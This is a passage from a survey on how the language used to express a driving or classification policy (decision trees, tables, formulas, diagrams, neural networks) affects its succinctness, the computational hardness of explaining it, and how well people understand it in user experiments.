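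Networks of threshold units are more succinct than any of these tree-based models. They also avoid the limit on linear formulas. To compute parity for nine lights, nine units can test whether at least 1 light is on, at least 2, and so on up to 9. A tenth unit adds their outputs with alternating plus and minus signs, which gives 1 if an odd number of lights are on and 0 if an even number are.

### When no exact translation exists

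When inputs are continuous, an ordinary decision tree may be unable to express even a very simple rule. Suppose a car should move over whenever y > x, where x is its own speed and y is the speed of the car behind, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. An oblique tree needs only one test, whether y − x is positive. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed threshold, so each of its leaves covers a rectangle in the square of possible speeds. The line y = x passes through the inside of some of these rectangles, and because each leaf can give only one action, the tree will be wrong somewhere however many leaves it has.

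A tree can come close, however, by cutting the square into k vertical strips of equal width and, in each strip, choosing "move over" if y is above the value of x at the strip's midpoint. This tree has two leaves per strip, or 2k in all. In each strip, it differs from the rule on two triangles, one on each side of the midpoint. Each triangle has a base and height of 1/(2k), so their combined area is 1/(4k²). Over all k strips, the total area is k × 1/(4k²) = 1/(4k).

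Ten leaves therefore give an error of 5%, and 50 leaves give 1%. An error of 0.1% takes 500 leaves.

No other arrangement of the tests does better. If the line y = x runs through a leaf's rectangle over a horizontal distance d, then the rectangle contains a d-by-d square with the line as its diagonal, and the leaf is wrong on one half of that square, an area of d²/2. These distances add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. A tree with L leaves must therefore be wrong on an area of at least 1/(2L), which is the error the strips achieve.

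The 95% fidelity figure assumes that all pairs of speeds are equally common. In steady traffic, however, neighbouring cars travel at similar speeds, and the ten-leaf tree's errors all lie near the line where the two speeds are equal. If x and y never differ by more than 0.02, the tree gives the wrong action about 45% of the time.

Anyone comparing a tree with a formula for this rule has to choose between a short tree that is often wrong and a long tree that is seldom wrong. Neither tree is equivalent to the formula. If readers did better with the ten-leaf tree than with y > x, it could be because the tree's policy is simpler.

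### Which questions are hard for which models

Barceló and colleagues, who found that decision diagrams and linear models each win on one question, also studied neural networks and a fourth question, whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the action | P | P | NP-complete |
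| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of situations with a given action | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Given the right evidence, a computer can at least quickly check a "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem or a "no" answer to a coNP-complete one. For example, checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason for a neural network's action is coNP-complete. To show that it isn't, one only has to produce a situation in which those inputs stay the same and the action changes. To find the smallest sufficient reason, a computer must search through many sets and solve that coNP-complete problem for each one, which is roughly what Σ₂ᵖ means. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions rather than finding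 one, and researchers generally believe that they are harder still.

The first three questions are easy to answer for linear models because each input contributes separately. Suppose a car slows down if 4x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4 ≥ 5, and all four lights are on, for a sum of 10. We can find the smallest change that reverses the decision by switching off the lights with the largest weights first. Without x1 the sum is 6, still enough, and without x1 and x2 it is 3, so two changes are needed. We can find the smallest sufficient reason by keeping the lights with the largest weights. Here x1 and x2 together contribute 7, which is enough whatever the others do. No such shortcut works for trees in general. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for plain decision trees, not only for diagrams whose branches rejoin.

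Counting is hard for linear models with large, irregular weights because a computer has to find how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, and nobody knows a good shortcut. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is efficient when the weights are small whole numbers, because a computer can keep a table of how many combinations produce each total. This covers the scoring systems Rudin recommends, which assign a few points per item. For larger weights, an efficient method can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. For neural networks, small weights don't help, and no such approximation method exists under standard assumptions.

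This analysis supports the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models, except that exact counting is equally hard for networks and linear models. Barceló and colleagues also used a finer measure to distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Under an extra assumption, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than for the same kind with 6.

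However, all of these classes measure effort against the size of the model, which can mislead when one language is far more succinct than another. Suppose a policy slows the car if at least 21 of 41 lights are on. Counting is quick for a tree in the sense that the time grows in step with the tree's size, but the tree for this policy has more than 500 billion leaves. The equivalent diagram has 441 tests, and counting is also easy for the equivalent formula because its weights are 1. Trees look good for counting only because the measure leaves out the work of writing out the tree.

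### Questions about the whole policy

The questions so far mostly concern one situation at a time. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) asked similar questions about the whole policy and found that the ranking can reverse. Linear models were the easy ones for a single situation. But finding the smallest set of inputs that settles the action in every situation, which amounts to finding the inputs that ever matter, is coNP-complete for linear models and in P for decision diagrams.

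The reversal happens in diagrams because a single situation can have a vast number of competing explanations. When all nine lights are on, any five of them are a sufficient reason to slow down, and none of these 126 sets is still sufficient with a light removed. Bassan and colleagues proved that the policy as a whole has only one minimal set of inputs. A computer can therefore drop unneeded inputs one at a time, in any order, and always end up with that set.

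Linear models are harder to judge as a whole because a weight may have no effect on the action. In the formula 4x1 + 4x2 + x3 ≥ 4, the third light has a weight of 1 but never changes the action, because the first two lights contribute 0, 4 or 8, and adding 1 never carries the total across the threshold. A reader can check this by hand with three lights, but with many lights and irregular weights, a computer has to determine whether some combination of the other lights falls short of the threshold by no more than the weight in question, which is a well-known hard problem. A reader who assumes that every term in a short formula matters could therefore be wrong, and the mistake may be hard to discover.

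*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the requirement that a sufficient reason settle the action with certainty. It only has to do so with some minimum probability, say 90%, when the remaining inputs vary at random. This makes the problem harder for a single situation. For decision trees, even finding a sufficient reason from which no input can be dropped becomes NP-hard, though it is easy when certainty is required.

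In the three-light policy, a true fact can make the right answer look less likely. Suppose the road is wet, the gap is long and there is no fog, so the car keeps its speed. The car does this in four of the eight possible situations, but in only one of the four where the road is wet. Learning only that the road is wet lowers the chance of predicting the action from 1/2 to 1/4, so a computer can't tell whether a set of inputs is minimal by dropping one at a time. Averaged over all eight situations, however, knowing the state of the road raises the chance from 1/2 to 5/8. Bassan and colleagues proved that extra inputs never lower this average, so dropping inputs one at a time works for the average.

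They also showed that when the situations come from a fixed, finite set of data, the averaged version can be solved in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, so trees have no advantage on this question. The ranking of languages therefore depends on whether one asks about a single decision or the whole policy, and on whether one demands certainty.

In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) surveyed results on two types of explanation: changes that would alter a model's decision, and changes that would leave it the same. They found that these explanations are often hard to compute, and proved that, under certain assumptions, they are also hard to approximate well. They discuss the implications for both researchers and regulators, since a law that requires such explanations may require something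 that no company can compute for its model.

### What the hardness results assume

The error of the vertical strips and the clause and leaf counts for the nine lights follow from geometry and counting, without any assumptions, so a faster algorithm could not change them.

The complexity results, by contrast, depend on an unproved assumption. Researchers have proved that some problems are NP-complete, but they only believe that these problems have no efficient solution, because P might equal NP. If it does, finding the smallest sufficient reason would be in P for trees, linear models and neural networks, and only the counting differences in the table above might remain. The question was still open in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that P and NP are surely different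 but that researchers have no good approach to a proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether any combination of inputs satisfies a CNF formula with three inputs in each clause. For a driving policy in that form, this is the question of whether the car ever slows down. ETH held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) time for n inputs, for some fixed c greater than 0. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than that for every such c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which a Claude model found independently. Both algorithms can also count the solutions.

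The refutation of ETH changes little here, because Barceló and colleagues rely on P ≠ NP and similar assumptions instead, and the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithms also don't extend to all NP problems, because translating another problem into 3-SAT can add a great many inputs. Any claim that relied on ETH to show that some explanation takes exponential time to compute has lost its support, but it may still be true.

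The refutation has no practical effect on any policy people could write down. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 inputs and clauses, which is too many for any computer to store.

### The invariance theorem

One theorem seems to promise that the choice of language hardly matters. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program in language U that produces x, where x could be the full list of a policy's actions. In the 1960s, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found that for any two general-purpose programming languages U and V,

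|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on U and V but not on x. The proof is short. Someone who has a program in V can run it in U by putting an interpreter in front of it, that is, a program written in U that carries out instructions in V. The interpreter has a fixed length, however long the program is. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

This doesn't contradict the exponential gaps above, because the theorem only compares programs written in general-purpose languages. Trees, DNF formulas and linear formulas are not general-purpose languages. For example, nobody can write an interpreter as a decision tree. A parity policy can therefore take one line of code but two million leaves as a decision tree without violating the theorem.

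Even between programming languages, the constant c can be larger than the programs being compared. Suppose the interpreters take 1,000 bytes. A policy for nine lights is a list of 512 one-bit actions, which fits in 64 bytes. With a few more bytes to look up the right entry, any such policy has a program much shorter than c. The theorem then allows almost any ranking of these policies. If U has a built-in command for parity and V has one for "at least half", the parity policy might take 5 bytes in U and 40 in V, and the "at least half" policy the reverse. The two languages would then rank the policies in opposite orders, and the differences of 35 bytes are well within the limit of 1,000.

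The theorem guarantees that the shorter of two policies in one language is also shorter in the other only if their lengths in the first language differ by more than 2c. If K_U(a) > K_U(b) + 2c, then K_V(a) ≥ K_U(a) − c > K_U(b) + c ≥ K_V(b). If c is 1,000 bytes, the lengths must differ by more than 2,000 bytes, or about a page of text, while Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests take up perhaps 200 bytes.

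A constant of this size would be negligible for a system whose shortest program is gigabytes long. But no algorithm can compute K in general, so nobody could make the comparison exactly, and people could not read a program that long in any language.

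## Experiments that show people the same policy in different forms

Researchers have rarely given people one policy in several forms and measured how well they understood each. In the clearest positive result, people predicted a simulated car's actions better from a tree than from text. In most of the other experiments, people performed about equally well with each form. But the tasks differed greatly. Participants who applied a short rule to one situation were nearly always right, while those who had to judge everything that a set of rules allows were wrong more often than right.

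### Predicting a car on a highway

Tambwekar and colleagues recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe the same experiment in a later paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Participants began with a one-minute video of a car on a three-lane highway. They then watched four eight-second clips and predicted after each one what the car would do next, choosing from five options that included "none of the above". They also rated their confidence. Afterwards they made the same four predictions again, this time with the car's policy in front of them. Each person received it in one of four forms:

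- a decision tree
- basic text
- modified text, with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into one score:

score = (sum of c × δ with the policy) − (sum of c × δ without it)

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c runs from 0.2 ("not confident") to 1 ("extremely confident"). This definition is from the earlier paper; the later one mixes up the labels for before and after.

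Suppose someone starts with two correct and two wrong predictions, all at a confidence of 0.6, for a total of 0. When given the policy, the same person gets three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, so the score is 2. People can also raise their score by becoming more confident, without correcting any predictions. Someone who has three right and one wrong both times, and whose confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8 throughout, gains 0.8 points. The number of correct predictions is therefore easier to interpret.

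On that measure, people given the tree got 1.26 more of the four predictions right than people given modified text, and 1.14 more than people given basic text. These regression estimates, which account for other factors, are large, at around 30 percentage points. On the combined score, readers of the tree were 2.52 points ahead of readers of the modified text, and readers of the program were 1.41 points ahead. Neither paper reports a significant gap between the tree and the program, which have the same branching structure, so the experiment is evidence for trees over prose but not over code.

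Participants rated the modified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, even though the program helped them more than the modified text did on the combined score. They also found the program harder to use than any other form, and one person called it "functionally useless" for the task.

Computing experience changed the ranking. Among people with little experience, modified text gained 2.16 points on the tree and 1.44 on the program in the combined score. These gains should probably be subtracted from the overall gaps of 2.52 and 1.41, which would leave the tree about 0.36 points ahead of modified text and the program about level with it. The number of correct predictions follows the same pattern, with the tree's lead over modified text falling from 1.26 to about 0.25.

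Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, so on this reading the tree's large advantage would rest on about a dozen people per form. When the researchers weighted correct answers by confidence, experience seemed to widen a lead that the tree already had, which fits this reading less well. Average scores for each group would show whether the reading is right.

It is also unclear how closely the text matched the tree. According to the earlier paper, the basic text came from a dataset in which online workers had built small decision trees and described them in their own words, but according to the later paper, a template generated it from the tree. A person's description may be vaguer than the tree and so give readers less information. A template is more faithful but tends to be repetitive. One reader found the modified text repetitive too, and wanted single sentences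 that "just said left or right instead of having a statement for each."

Participants also had to judge from a clip where the other cars were before they could apply the policy, so some errors may have come from misjudging the traffic. That should have affected all four groups about equally. Half of the versions of the opening video ended in a crash, and people who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the system but did not score lower.

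A team with some of the same members got a different ranking in another driving task. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues had 30 people direct a car through a simulated city. At each junction the system suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a picture with the relevant regions highlighted, or a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognize these by an irrelevant factor in the explanation, such as the weather. Participants preferred the sentences and made fewer mistakes with them.

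The two results are compatible. A reader can easily spot the word "weather" in a sentence, but someone predicting what a car will do on a highway has to find the rule that covers the current traffic, and a tree's branches help with that. Cognitive fit theory would predict this reversal, but the reversal only weakly supports the theory because the city experiment differed in many other ways. For example, each of its explanations covered a single suggestion that the researchers had written up by hand, so nobody read a whole policy.

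### Checking a rule against one situation

The forms in the highway experiment looked quite different from one another. Booth and colleagues kept the appearance constant and varied the logical structure, by turning every formula into an indented list in English. In this style, the DNF version of the three-light driving policy would look like this:

```
Slow down when one or more of:
    both of:
        the road is wet
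        the gap is short
    both of:
        the road is wet
        there is fog
    both of:
        the gap is short
        there is fog
```

And an ordered decision diagram would look like this:

```
Slow down when one or both of:
    both of:
        the road is wet
        one or both of:
            the gap is short
            both of:
                the gap is not short
                there is fog
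    all of:
        the road is not wet
        the gap is short
        there is fog
```

The two lists are equivalent. The DNF list is flatter, while the alternatives in the diagram never overlap.

Booth and colleagues tested eight such forms on 25 people at MIT, who each answered 60 questions in about an hour. The questions covered highway driving, emergency triage and chopsticks, a two-player finger-counting game. For each question, participants saw a situation and a rule, and said whether the rule applied. To stop people from relying on common sense, the researchers mixed in rules from badly designed agents, such as a car that merges left when there is a vehicle to its left.

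Participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. The feature that distinguishes DNF from the other forms had no detectable effect on accuracy, time or confidence. The subject matter had a clear effect on all three. Most participants said chopsticks was the hardest, and some of them blamed the arithmetic. Longer formulas took more time and lowered confidence.

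Booth and colleagues tested six features of logical structure on three measures, and three of the 18 results were significant. People were less accurate with negated connectives, such as "none of", took longer with forms built like a decision diagram, and were more confident when the parts of an "and" shared no inputs. But about one test in 20 should come out significant by chance even if none of the features had any effect. The three p-values lie between 0.025 and 0.046, so none would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests, which requires a value below 0.003.

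Twenty-three of the 25 participants named "none of" as a difficult phrase, so the evidence against it is stronger than its p-value alone. When the researchers showed participants four examples at the end, most picked DNF or CNF as the easiest, although they had performed no better with either. Many said that DNF let them stop early.

Booth and colleagues planned to test ten forms but dropped two because people in the pilot sessions were unwilling to engage with such long formulas. One of the two was the plain list of every situation in which the agent acts. So the finding that form hardly matters applies only to forms short enough for people to read.

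### Judging everything that a specification allows

Someone who approves a robot for use needs to know how it will behave in more than one situation. Siu and colleagues tested this with a simple version of capture the flag. A blue team has to take a flag back to its home area on a grid while avoiding red players, who never move. A specification in temporal logic limits the routes the blue team may take. Many routes may satisfy the specification, and it is safe only if none of them runs into a red player.

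The 62 participants decided whether every permitted route would win. They could call the specification valid, invalid because no route could satisfy it, or invalid because some permitted route would lose. Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and appeared as raw formulas, as English with one condition per line, or as decision trees. Participants practised all three forms beforehand.

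On average, the participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so a person who approved every specification without reading it would have averaged 50%, which is better than the participants did as a group.

Siu and colleagues found no detectable effect of format. Even the English version, which removed all the unfamiliar symbols, did not measurably improve accuracy. The number of symbols and the depth of nesting had no detectable effect either. Accuracy did rise with familiarity with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such specifications, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants who considered themselves familiar with the field were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

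The most worrying result is that participants tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. When a specification was valid, participants were right more often than wrong, by 0.82 standard deviations. When it allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning route and stop when they find it. Finding one shows that the robot can win, but participants were asked whether it must win. Reviewers who search this way will tend to miss faults that allow a loss.

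The answer options may have exaggerated the bias. A person who rejected an invalid specification for the wrong reason presumably got no credit, whereas a valid one could only be approved or rejected. However, an experiment with only two options also shows signs of the bias. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied students and researchers who had learned a related temporal logic. For some questions, participants judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people did better than in capture the flag, but had more trouble when the sequence did not satisfy the formula. In one round of the study, their accuracy on such questions was not reliably above 50%.

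Greenman and colleagues also found that people made the most errors when translating English into formulas. Writing a specification usually requires this translation, because the writer starts from an intention in plain language. If the writer makes a mistake, a reader who understands the formula perfectly can still approve the wrong behaviour.

Siu and colleagues also looked for other support in the 25 papers, published from 2012 to 2022, that called temporal logic interpretable without testing it on people. In three of the papers, the researchers cited social science research but did not build it into their algorithms. The claims could still be true, but without tests the 25 papers add almost no evidence for them.

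*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better training would help, using a similar game with 55 adults. Participants judged ten specifications, now with 43 to 97 symbols, and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group just answered. The other two had to "show their work" by drawing three winning routes before they could approve a specification, or one losing route before they could reject it. For one of these two groups, software also checked that each route obeyed the specification.

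| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Had to draw routes | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Had to draw routes, with software checks | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing routes nearly doubled the time people spent. Without the software checks, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification, so many participants were reasoning about behaviour that the robot could never show. Overall accuracy was 65%, up from 45% in the earlier experiment, but the accuracy expected from random guessing also rose, from 33% to 50%. The training can't explain the rise in accuracy, because the group that only answered questions did nearly as well as the others.

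The bias towards approval did not reappear. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. One possible reason is that approval took more work, since it required three routes and rejection only one, though this applied to only two of the three groups. The experiment did not compare formats. A single practice session did not teach people to check specifications well, but people who work with specifications every day might still learn to.

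### Preferences point in several directions

Siu and colleagues' participants preferred English to formulas and trees, although they were no more accurate with it. Participants in the highway experiment also preferred text, even though they made worse predictions with it than with the tree. These results could mean that people simply like prose, but they don't establish it.

*In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite preference. It reports four studies on logical proofs, which show step by step why a conclusion follows from a set of statements. Like a policy, a proof can be presented as a tree or as running text with the same content.

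In their first study, 16 students with some knowledge of logic read proofs about medical terms. One of the proofs explained why a database implied that amputating a finger meant amputating the whole hand. Each proof came in a long or a short version, and as a tree or as text. The students ranked the four combinations from easiest (1) to most difficult (4):

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, median rank | 1.5 | 2 |
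| Text, median rank | 2 | 3.5 |

The students also rated each proof just after reading it. They rated the short versions as easier, whether trees or text. The short versions left out or merged some easy steps, so they contained slightly less than the long ones.

Some participants spotted an odd medical claim without following the proof, so the researchers switched to nonsense words in a larger study with 173 people. A typical statement read "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". Participants saw proofs as trees and as text, each in a fixed version and an interactive version that revealed the proof piece by piece. The form made no detectable difference to how many questions they answered correctly or to how comprehensible they rated each proof right after reading it, but when they ranked the four versions at the end, they tended to place trees above text.

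It also came mostly from participants who had done well on a short intelligence test. In a separate study of 101 people, scores on that test had accounted for 30% of the variation in performance on logic tasks, so Alrabbaa and colleagues expected that stronger and weaker reasoners might benefit from different forms. They found no evidence of this. A final study, in which 108 people each saw only trees or only text, was meant to test the idea more cleanly. The intelligence test did not predict performance in that study, so the researchers abandoned the rest of the analysis.

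These preferences may be less contradictory than they look, because people may like both familiar words and a visible structure, and choose whichever form offers more of both. In capture the flag, only the English version spelled out the symbols, and several participants said this was why they liked it. In the study with nonsense words, the trees contained ordinary sentences, so text no longer had that advantage. The modified text in the highway experiment was indented, which gave it some of the layout of a tree. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an experimenter could do so by comparing symbols and words, each presented in both a tree and a paragraph.

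People's preference for a form matters in practice even when it doesn't predict how well they perform with it, because they may refuse to read a form they dislike, as participants in Booth and colleagues' pilot sessions did. But a reviewer who enjoys reading a specification may still approve a faulty one.

### Recent comparisons that change the policy as well

Two papers from 2026 compare forms that people might use, but the forms differ in content. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar started with equations that predict whether a borrower will default. One equation multiplied together 42 features of the loan, each raised to its own power. They simplified such equations in several ways, such as dropping weak features, keeping only the direction of each effect, or turning the equation into a scorecard with a few whole-number points.

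The example uses three warning signs for a credit card applicant. A scorecard gives 5 points for high use of existing credit, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for a low age, and flags anyone with at least 6 points. A simpler tally ignores the points and flags anyone with at least two of the three signs.

For a young applicant who has just started a first job and uses little credit, the tally counts two signs and flags the application, while the scorecard adds 3 + 1 = 4 points and does not flag it. The two forms would give this applicant different decisions, even though they look like versions of one policy.

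Lumadjeng and colleagues showed the forms to finance and risk professionals and to AI researchers. Participants found the simplified forms more readable, and their preferences depended on their profession, which fits the view that readability depends on the reader. But the simpler versions also contained simpler policies, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the form. The researchers measured what was lost in simplifying and found that a simplified rule can still predict default well even when it no longer follows the original equation closely.

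Unlike the older experiments, *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tests whether people can still use a form when they can no longer see it. Participants learned an AI's behaviour from rules, from weights on each input, or from a mixture of the two, and then predicted its output with and without an explanation on display.

People who had rules were right 78.7% of the time on a mushroom dataset while they could see the rules, and 63.9% of the time when they could not. On a wine dataset, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. For people who had weights or the mixture, being able to see them made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, and that people absorb weights more easily.

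That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the weights had never helped much. Rules and weights also convey different information about the AI, so this is not a test of equivalent descriptions. Still, the distinction between reading and remembering seems important. A form that suits an auditor, who can keep a decision tree on the desk, may not suit a driver, who has to anticipate from memory what a car will do.

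### What the experiments could have missed

When researchers find no significant difference between two forms, their data may fit a difference that matters in practice just as well as no difference at all. A null result is more informative when the task gave people room to do better or worse and the researchers collected more data.

| Experiment | Average score | Random guessing | Why a difference might not show |
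|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | 92.6% | 50% | Nearly all answers were right |
| Siu and colleagues | 45% | 33% | Approving everything would score 50% |
| Alrabbaa and colleagues, nonsense words | 20% (2.36 of 12) | about 14%, if each question had one right answer | Nearly all answers were wrong |

Average accuracy in Booth and colleagues' experiment was so high that it left little room for improvement (a ceiling effect). The 25 participants gave 1,500 answers, of which about 110 were wrong, or around 14 for each of the eight forms. With about 190 answers per form, a direct comparison of two forms would miss even a serious difference, such as true error rates of 5% and 10%, roughly half the time. Response times leave more room for differences, but Booth and colleagues found little effect of form there either.

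Alrabbaa and colleagues had the reverse problem, a floor effect. Their questions were so difficult that most people may have been close to guessing, and a better form can't help readers who don't understand either one. They acknowledge this and add that any differences between groups of readers may have been too small for their experiments to detect. They also suspect that some online participants rushed, since pay didn't depend on effort.

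The null result from capture the flag is harder to dismiss. If each of the 62 people saw about ten cases in each form, chance alone would typically move the gap between two forms by about 3 percentage points, so the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting a gap of 10 points. This rough calculation ignores that some cases were harder than others. The result is also little evidence about whether form matters in a task that people can do. Participants who approved a specification after finding one winning route were using a poor strategy, and a different format was unlikely to help them much unless it changed that strategy.

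The training experiment was much less sensitive, with about 15 people per group after the researchers removed those who gave up. People who drew routes with software checks scored 5 points higher than people who only answered, but the plausible range runs from about 6 points worse to 16 points better. The training might therefore be useless or well worth the extra 20 minutes.

The readers also differed. Booth and colleagues' participants rated their familiarity with logic at 3.6 out of 5 on average, while 61% of those who read the nonsense proofs had never worked with propositional logic. An effect of form is hard to detect when fairly experienced readers get easy questions or when beginners get very hard ones. Researchers have found such effects under other conditions, both in the highway experiment and in a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, where beginners did best with decision tables.

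To show that two forms are equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If they chose 5 percentage points, gave each form to a separate group, and found that individual scores varied as much as they did in capture the flag, they would need about 275 people per form by a standard calculation. The highway experiment, the largest of those that compared policies, had about 58.

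## Whether the language or something else makes the difference

A decision table can contain exactly what a decision tree contains. For the three-light driving policy, the table needs one column for each of the tree's six leaves:

| Wet road | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fog | – | yes | no | yes | no | – |
| Action | slow down | slow down | keep speed | slow down | keep speed | keep speed |

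A dash means that fog makes no difference. Each of the eight situations falls into exactly one column, which makes this a "single-hit" table. If people read it faster than the tree, the reason may be that tables suit human readers better. But it could also be that each warning has its own row, which the eye can follow, and a writer could line up if-then rules in the same way. Researchers who rank tables, trees and rules have seldom separated these explanations, and some changed the policy as well as the form.

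### Tables, trees and rules

The best-known result favours tables. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues tested 51 business students on credit-scoring models in four forms: tables, binary trees, propositional rules (which test one input at a time) and oblique rules (which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold). The students had no experience with any of these formats. They classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent, according to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016). They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and clearly preferred them in a vote afterwards.

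An older comparison points the other way. In *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree*, Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues (1992) studied the two forms as tools that systems analysts use to set out conditional logic for programmers and check it with users. Lage and colleagues summarize the outcome as a preference for trees over tables in games. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students which model in each pair was easier to understand, and trees did better than rules.

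These rankings isolate the effect of form only if the forms expressed the same classifier. A table, an ordinary tree and a set of propositional rules can always express the same classifier, because all three test one input at a time. Three of the four formats that Huysmans and colleagues used could therefore have been equivalent, as could the tables and trees that Subramanian and colleagues compared. An oblique rule that adds up continuous amounts such as income and debt generally has no exact counterpart in the other three forms, for the same reason that no ordinary tree captures y > x. If tables beat oblique rules, the tables may have expressed a simpler classifier as well as used a simpler format.

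Allahyari and Lavesson used three algorithms that learn trees and three that learn rules, and each algorithm built its own model from the data, so the models were not equivalent. If the rule-learning algorithms tended to produce odd conditions, students would have found their models harder to understand even if they had been written as trees.

The conflicting results on tables and trees have several possible explanations. Huysmans and colleagues measured performance as well as preference, and the two often differ. Their readers were beginners from a business school, who had presumably seen more spreadsheets than tree diagrams. The subject also differed, with one study using a game and the other credit applications. Any explanation based on that difference would be after the fact. A game does unfold move by move, like a tree, while a credit application arrives all at once, like a row in a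 table, but one could have found an equally plausible explanation for the opposite results.

In a reinforcement learning study, too, the policy changed along with the form. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of if-then rules read in order) and a simplified neural network. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five situations. They finished sooner with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret and use.

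However, the tree earned an average reward of 499.5 and the list 414.4, on a task where the best policies earned 500, so the two almost certainly acted differently in some situations. Participants also didn't see the network as trained, because the researchers had reduced each weight to one of two values to make the sums easier. The researchers report times and ratings but not accuracy, so some participants may have worked quickly but made mistakes.

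The experiment still supports the practical advice to give people the tree instead of the network. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the tree would still do better than a small network that made the same decisions.

### Length and depth

Lage and colleagues kept the language fixed to test the effect of length alone. Their participants read decision sets, which are lists of separate rules, about the meals or medicines that would suit a particular alien. Participants had no prior beliefs about what suits aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions.

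Each extra line added about 1.1 seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, so going from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds. Each extra term in a rule's outcome added about 2 seconds. The type of question mattered more, as people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the answer than to make a recommendation from the rules. Each newly defined concept added about 6 seconds, but repeating a condition in several lines had no clear effect. None of these changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed.

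At 1.1 seconds a line, the 126-clause formula for nine warning lights would take a reader over two minutes longer than a single line. This is only an illustration, because the longest explanation in the experiment had ten lines and few people would keep up that pace for 126.

A tree's total length is a poor guide to how long it takes to find one answer in it. Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people, 52 of whom finished the survey, about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. The researchers also recorded "question depth", how far down the tree a reader had to go to find the answer.

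When people only had to classify an animal, greater depth significantly increased response times in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, and only on nontrivial questions. Accuracy didn't change, but 97.6% of the answers were right, which left little room for differences.

By contrast, when people rated whole trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves across 11 trees. This fits Lipton's distinction between contemplating a whole model and tracing one prediction.

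Negation had a larger effect than depth, the number of leaves or the number of branches at each test. People took longer and made more mistakes when they had to check a negated statement against a tree. Negation alone could therefore produce a large gap in speed and accuracy between two languages.

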